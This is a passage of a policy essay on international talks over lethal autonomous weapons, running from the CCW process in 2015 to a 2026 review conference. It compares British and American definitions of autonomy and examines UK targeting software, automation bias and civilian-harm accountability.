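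Boulanin sorts the states into four groups. Nine supported a ban, and none of them was a leading developer of the technology. Another 18, including Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, saw meaningful human control as a possible basis for rules. The UK belonged to a third group with Australia, Canada, France, Israel and the United States, which valued the military advantages of autonomy and did not want to rush. China, India and Russia also valued those advantages, but feared that an arms race would leave them further behind the United States.

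China asked why states had made treaties against particular weapons if the duty to review new ones was enough, a difficult question for those who relied on weapons reviews. Human Rights Watch added that military lawyers had also called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary. These precedents show that a general duty to obey the law does not make a specific ban redundant. They are weaker evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would be workable, because a blinding laser is a recognisable device with one purpose, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

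### Decision by consensus

Biontino, the chair, reported that a common understanding had emerged, including a rejection of fully autonomous weapons that decide to use force against people without human intervention. This went further than anything the states had agreed. He wrote the report on his own responsibility, so the delegations did not have to approve its wording and were not bound by it. Boulanin warns against taking the silence of many states as consent.

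CCW members next discussed the issue at their annual meeting on 12 and 13 November 2015, three weeks after POST published its briefing. Germany, Ireland, Poland and Switzerland wanted a formal Group of Governmental Experts, the usual step before members negotiate a protocol. France, the UK and the United States thought this premature. Members agreed to hold a third week of informal talks in April 2016 and to leave the decision on a formal group to a review conference in December 2016. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the experts could now also recommend further work, but only "by consensus".

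The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any state party can prevent a negotiation from starting or block the text at the end of it. A state that dislikes a ban does not have to argue against one in public. It can say each year that it is too early, and the others must then choose between what it will accept and nothing. Under this rule, the states agreed in November 2015 to another week of talks.

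The rule's one real advantage is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions had left the CCW and made their own treaties. Boulanin and Grip note that the cluster munitions treaty had 89 states parties by January 2015, but the main producers and users of those weapons had stayed out. Article 36 expected a ban to stigmatise autonomous weapons and so discourage even states that refused to join. Campaigners could again seek a separate treaty, but it might not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.

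## Where the two sides part, and what has happened since

In 2015, ministers and campaigners both said people should stay in control of weapons. They disagreed about which machines counted as fully autonomous, whether the law of war already covered them, and how much a person's approval is worth when a machine has done most of the work. They still disagree about all three, although the technology and the government's wording have changed.

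### What counts as fully autonomous

In August 2017 the Ministry of Defence issued formal doctrine on drones, Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, which kept the demanding idea of autonomy from its 2011 note. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, quotes the doctrine's definition of fully autonomous weapons as "machines with the ability to understand higher-level intent", able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control. A weapon meets this definition only if it understands what its commander is trying to achieve and can work out for itself how to do it.

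The American test, which Burt had in effect accepted in 2013, is only whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention.

Phalanx in automatic mode fails the British test for autonomy because it cannot understand the commander's aims, so the 2017 doctrine called it automated. It meets the American test because the crew does not have to do anything more after switching it on.

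Brimstone is harder to classify. With laser guidance, the aircrew choose the vehicle, and the missile meets neither test. In radar mode the missile picks the vehicle, which looks like selecting and engaging. But the Pentagon also has a class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only particular targets or groups of targets, and Watts puts homing munitions in it. A crew that fires several Brimstones at a column of tanks it has already found has arguably chosen the group, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. If the crew fires them into an area where there might be tanks, it has chosen only the kind of target. The same missile in the same mode could therefore fall into different categories depending on what the crew knew.

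The tests also give different results for loitering munitions, expendable aircraft that can search an area and then dive on a target. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, searches for enemy radars. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes this.

| System | Understands higher-level intent? | Selects and engages without further intervention? |
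|---|---|---|
| Reaper | No | No |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | No | Yes |
| Brimstone, laser guidance | No | No |
| Brimstone, radar search | No | Yes, unless the crew has already chosen the group of vehicles |
| Harpy | No | Yes |
| Quadcopter hunting people who fit a description (the 2015 open letter's example) | No | Yes |

Nothing in the table meets the British definition, so a promise not to build systems that meet it ruled out very little. The quadcopter meets the American definition, but so does Phalanx, which hardly anyone wants to ban. The quadcopter and Phalanx differ in what they shoot at, where and for how long, but neither definition includes those factors.

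Campaigners have since found a way round the problem. POST reported in October 2022 that Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit weapons that nobody could operate with meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It wanted rules on how forces use other autonomous systems. Under this scheme, forces could keep a ship's gun that shoots at missiles but not the quadcopter. Brimstone would probably be regulated rather than banned, though one could object that the tanks it targets have people inside.

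In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the British definition as out of step with other governments' and asked ministers to bring it into line. The government replied that it had no plans to change it. Watts complains that the definition set a very high, possibly unattainable standard, and that using a different definition from other states made it harder for Britain to lead the international debate. The first complaint is slightly weaker now that commercial AI agents take a general instruction and plan their own steps, since some systems might have met the definition before long.

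The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine. In December 2023 a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, asked the ministry to adopt a working definition. The government declined, saying that a narrow one could soon be out of date. Although it no longer has a definition, the ministry still makes the promise in its air power doctrine, updated in November 2022, which says that the UK has no armed autonomous aircraft and "has no intention of developing them".

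Readers can no longer look up what that sentence excludes. Watts wanted the ministry to clarify it because Britain had ordered the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition small enough to fit in a backpack. Its American maker says an operator must approve each strike and can call it off if, for example, a civilian appears. Company officials have said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Outsiders usually can't tell from published material whether an operator approves a weapon's strikes, so they depend on the ministry to say what its crews do.

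### Whether existing law is enough

The CCW's members set up a formal group of experts in December 2016, and in 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. These confirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the principles because they are not binding and don't specify how much a person has to do in an attack. POST noted in 2022 that the talks had reached no further consensus. Most participating states wanted new regulation, while the UK, the United States and Russia were among those arguing that existing law was adequate.

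Watts mentions that Britain, the United States and others jointly proposed a set of "principles and good practices". The proposal fits what ministers argued before 2015, that the law needs to be applied carefully but not added to.

The Lords committee on weapon systems tested that argument in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. The committee thought that integrating people and AI properly was essential to keeping the weapons lawful, and it wanted ministers to take a lead in the international talks. The government replied, according to Computer Weekly's summary, that caution was already built into all of its approach. In 2024 the UK told the UN Secretary-General that humanitarian law already provided a sufficient framework and that the CCW was the right place to discuss these weapons.

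The British position is strongest on weapons that plainly cannot obey the law. A drone that fires at anyone who moves in a town is already unlawful, and a new treaty would add little beyond clarity and stigma. The position is weaker on weapons whose lawfulness depends on disputed judgements, such as how long a missile may search before the crew's information is too old. Two governments can apply the same existing treaty in good faith, yet one may allow ten minutes and the other ten hours. A further agreement could set a limit, or at least oblige states to set and publish their own, neither of which existing law does.

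Support for binding rules has grown a great deal. Boulanin counted nine states in favour of a ban in 2015. In 2022 POST cited a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots of 83 states for a legally binding instrument and 12 against. In November 2026 the campaign published a statement titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 2015 figure is not quite comparable with the later ones, because a binding instrument could permit some of the weapons that a ban would prohibit.

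That majority faced the consensus rule at the CCW's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording of the drafts through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whether or not one supports a treaty.

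Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the main parts were all in square brackets, marking them as disputed. Under one draft, the new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". On Friday night the text replaced the protocol with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were removed by half past three.

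The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, and that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

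The argument over "codify" bears on the British case. States that resist even writing down existing law probably expect to be worse off if it is written down. They might lose a weapon they want, have to obey rules that their enemies ignore, or spend years arguing about what "meaningful" requires. The CCW cannot overrule them, so by preferring this forum, Britain accepted that Russia could decide how far the others went.

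Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, and Farge found some observers and former military officials who thought those states should at least be prepared to do so. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated this way. The main military powers stayed out of them and could stay out of a new one too.

"Pre-emptive" has become a less accurate description of a ban, because a treaty could still come before the weapons are in general use but probably not before their first use. Seven years after the British delegation said such weapons might never exist, POST wrote that the technical capability existed but that, apart from a few contested reports, armed forces did not let uncrewed offensive weapons fire without human authorisation. By November 2026, according to ABC News, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been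 used in some conflicts, though not widely. By the American definition, the signatories of the open letter were right to expect the weapons within years.

### Whether people stay in control in practice

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy and a policy statement called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and Britain opposes systems that don't have it "throughout their lifecycle". The degree of involvement can vary with the weapon and its use, because a rule strict enough for a drone crew watching a house would be impossible to follow when a ship's gun faces a missile.

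The policy does not set a minimum level of human involvement, whereas Article 36 had listed minimum requirements for each attack. The ministry's standard is wider, covering a weapon's whole life, including design and testing, but it does not clearly require a decision about each attack. It is unclear, for example, whether it would allow a missile to search a town for an hour if the crew had set the boundaries. *Killing By Code*, from Drone Wars, a British group that campaigns against armed drones, calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

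That goes a little too far, since a weapon with no human involvement at all would breach the policy. The two sides also agree on some practical measures. POST reports that the government and others suggest safeguards such as limits on how long a weapon may operate and over how large an area. But without published limits, an outsider cannot show that a particular weapon breaks the policy.

The UK's policy may not last in this form. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, from May 2026, reports that ministers were re-examining it after rapid advances in drone warfare, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". Campaigners had worried that this would happen with Taranis. Someone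 would also have to decide when removing the human is "required".

Most of the recent British argument, though, is about software that doesn't fire weapons. POSTnote 511 gave most prominence to remotely piloted aircraft and asked about banning future weapons. POSTnote 681, POST's October 2022 briefing on the subject, included a section on AI that searches large amounts of data and can suggest targets. It warned that such software, though unarmed, raises many of the same ethical issues as a weapon. The legal part of the briefing had changed much less. There was still no agreed definition, and the government still thought existing law was enough.

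The main British example is the Digital Targeting Web, a set of systems meant to connect whatever detects a target with whatever can hit it. The government has announced £1 billion for it, with a first working version due in 2026 and the full web in 2027. In its 2026 briefing on the project, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology describes the web's three parts as sensors, "deciders" and "effectors", which include weapons. In one of the briefing's hypothetical examples, a ship detects drones approaching a base and destroys some of them. Data on the others goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down.

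Neither definition of an autonomous weapon covers this. The software may find a target, rank it and propose a weapon, but a person still orders the attack and so is, in the lawyers' terms, in the loop. A treaty that covered only weapons able to fire unaided would not apply to the web. The danger is that the person may have little time to decide and no independent way to check what is on the screen. POST's 2022 briefing identifies both short decision times and "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output and neglect other evidence, as problems.

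Air defence crews have already had this problem. Watts writes that as operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them, some seem to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was choosing targets. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait, which had a human in the loop, shot down an RAF Tornado and killed both crew members after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

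Targeting software extends the problem to attacks on land, where civilians are much more likely to be nearby. Ukraine's government says that DELTA, its battlefield network, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. That averages one every 43 seconds, but many crews share the work, so the total does not prove that any one decision was hurried.

The most worrying evidence concerns an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites officials who told Bloomberg that some personnel at the command responsible had relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System, the American targeting software. This doesn't establish that the software caused the strike, and people make such mistakes without it. But it counts against treating a person's approval as sufficient proof of human control.

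Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to rule out a target. This resembles Arkin's ethical governor, applied to attacks that people are planning. It could help, as long as the second check does not repeat the errors of the first and staff do not come to rely on it in the same way.

British planners want both speed and safeguards. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists "Assume automation; prove trust" among its guiding criteria and asks suppliers to design for "machine-speed operations". It also asks for explanations of what the software does, policies written as code so that the system can apply them, and audit trails that nobody can alter. An audit trail would help investigators establish who approved what, but it would be less useful to the person approving an attack, who needs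 the information beforehand and enough time to use it.

RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 study by a London defence think tank, supports the concept but says its success depends on trust as well as technology and organisation. Trust ought to follow from results, which for targeting software include how many civilians die in the attacks it supports. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without that record, the ministry cannot show that its decision-makers are catching the software's mistakes, nor can British officers who expect machines to spare civilians show that the machines do so.
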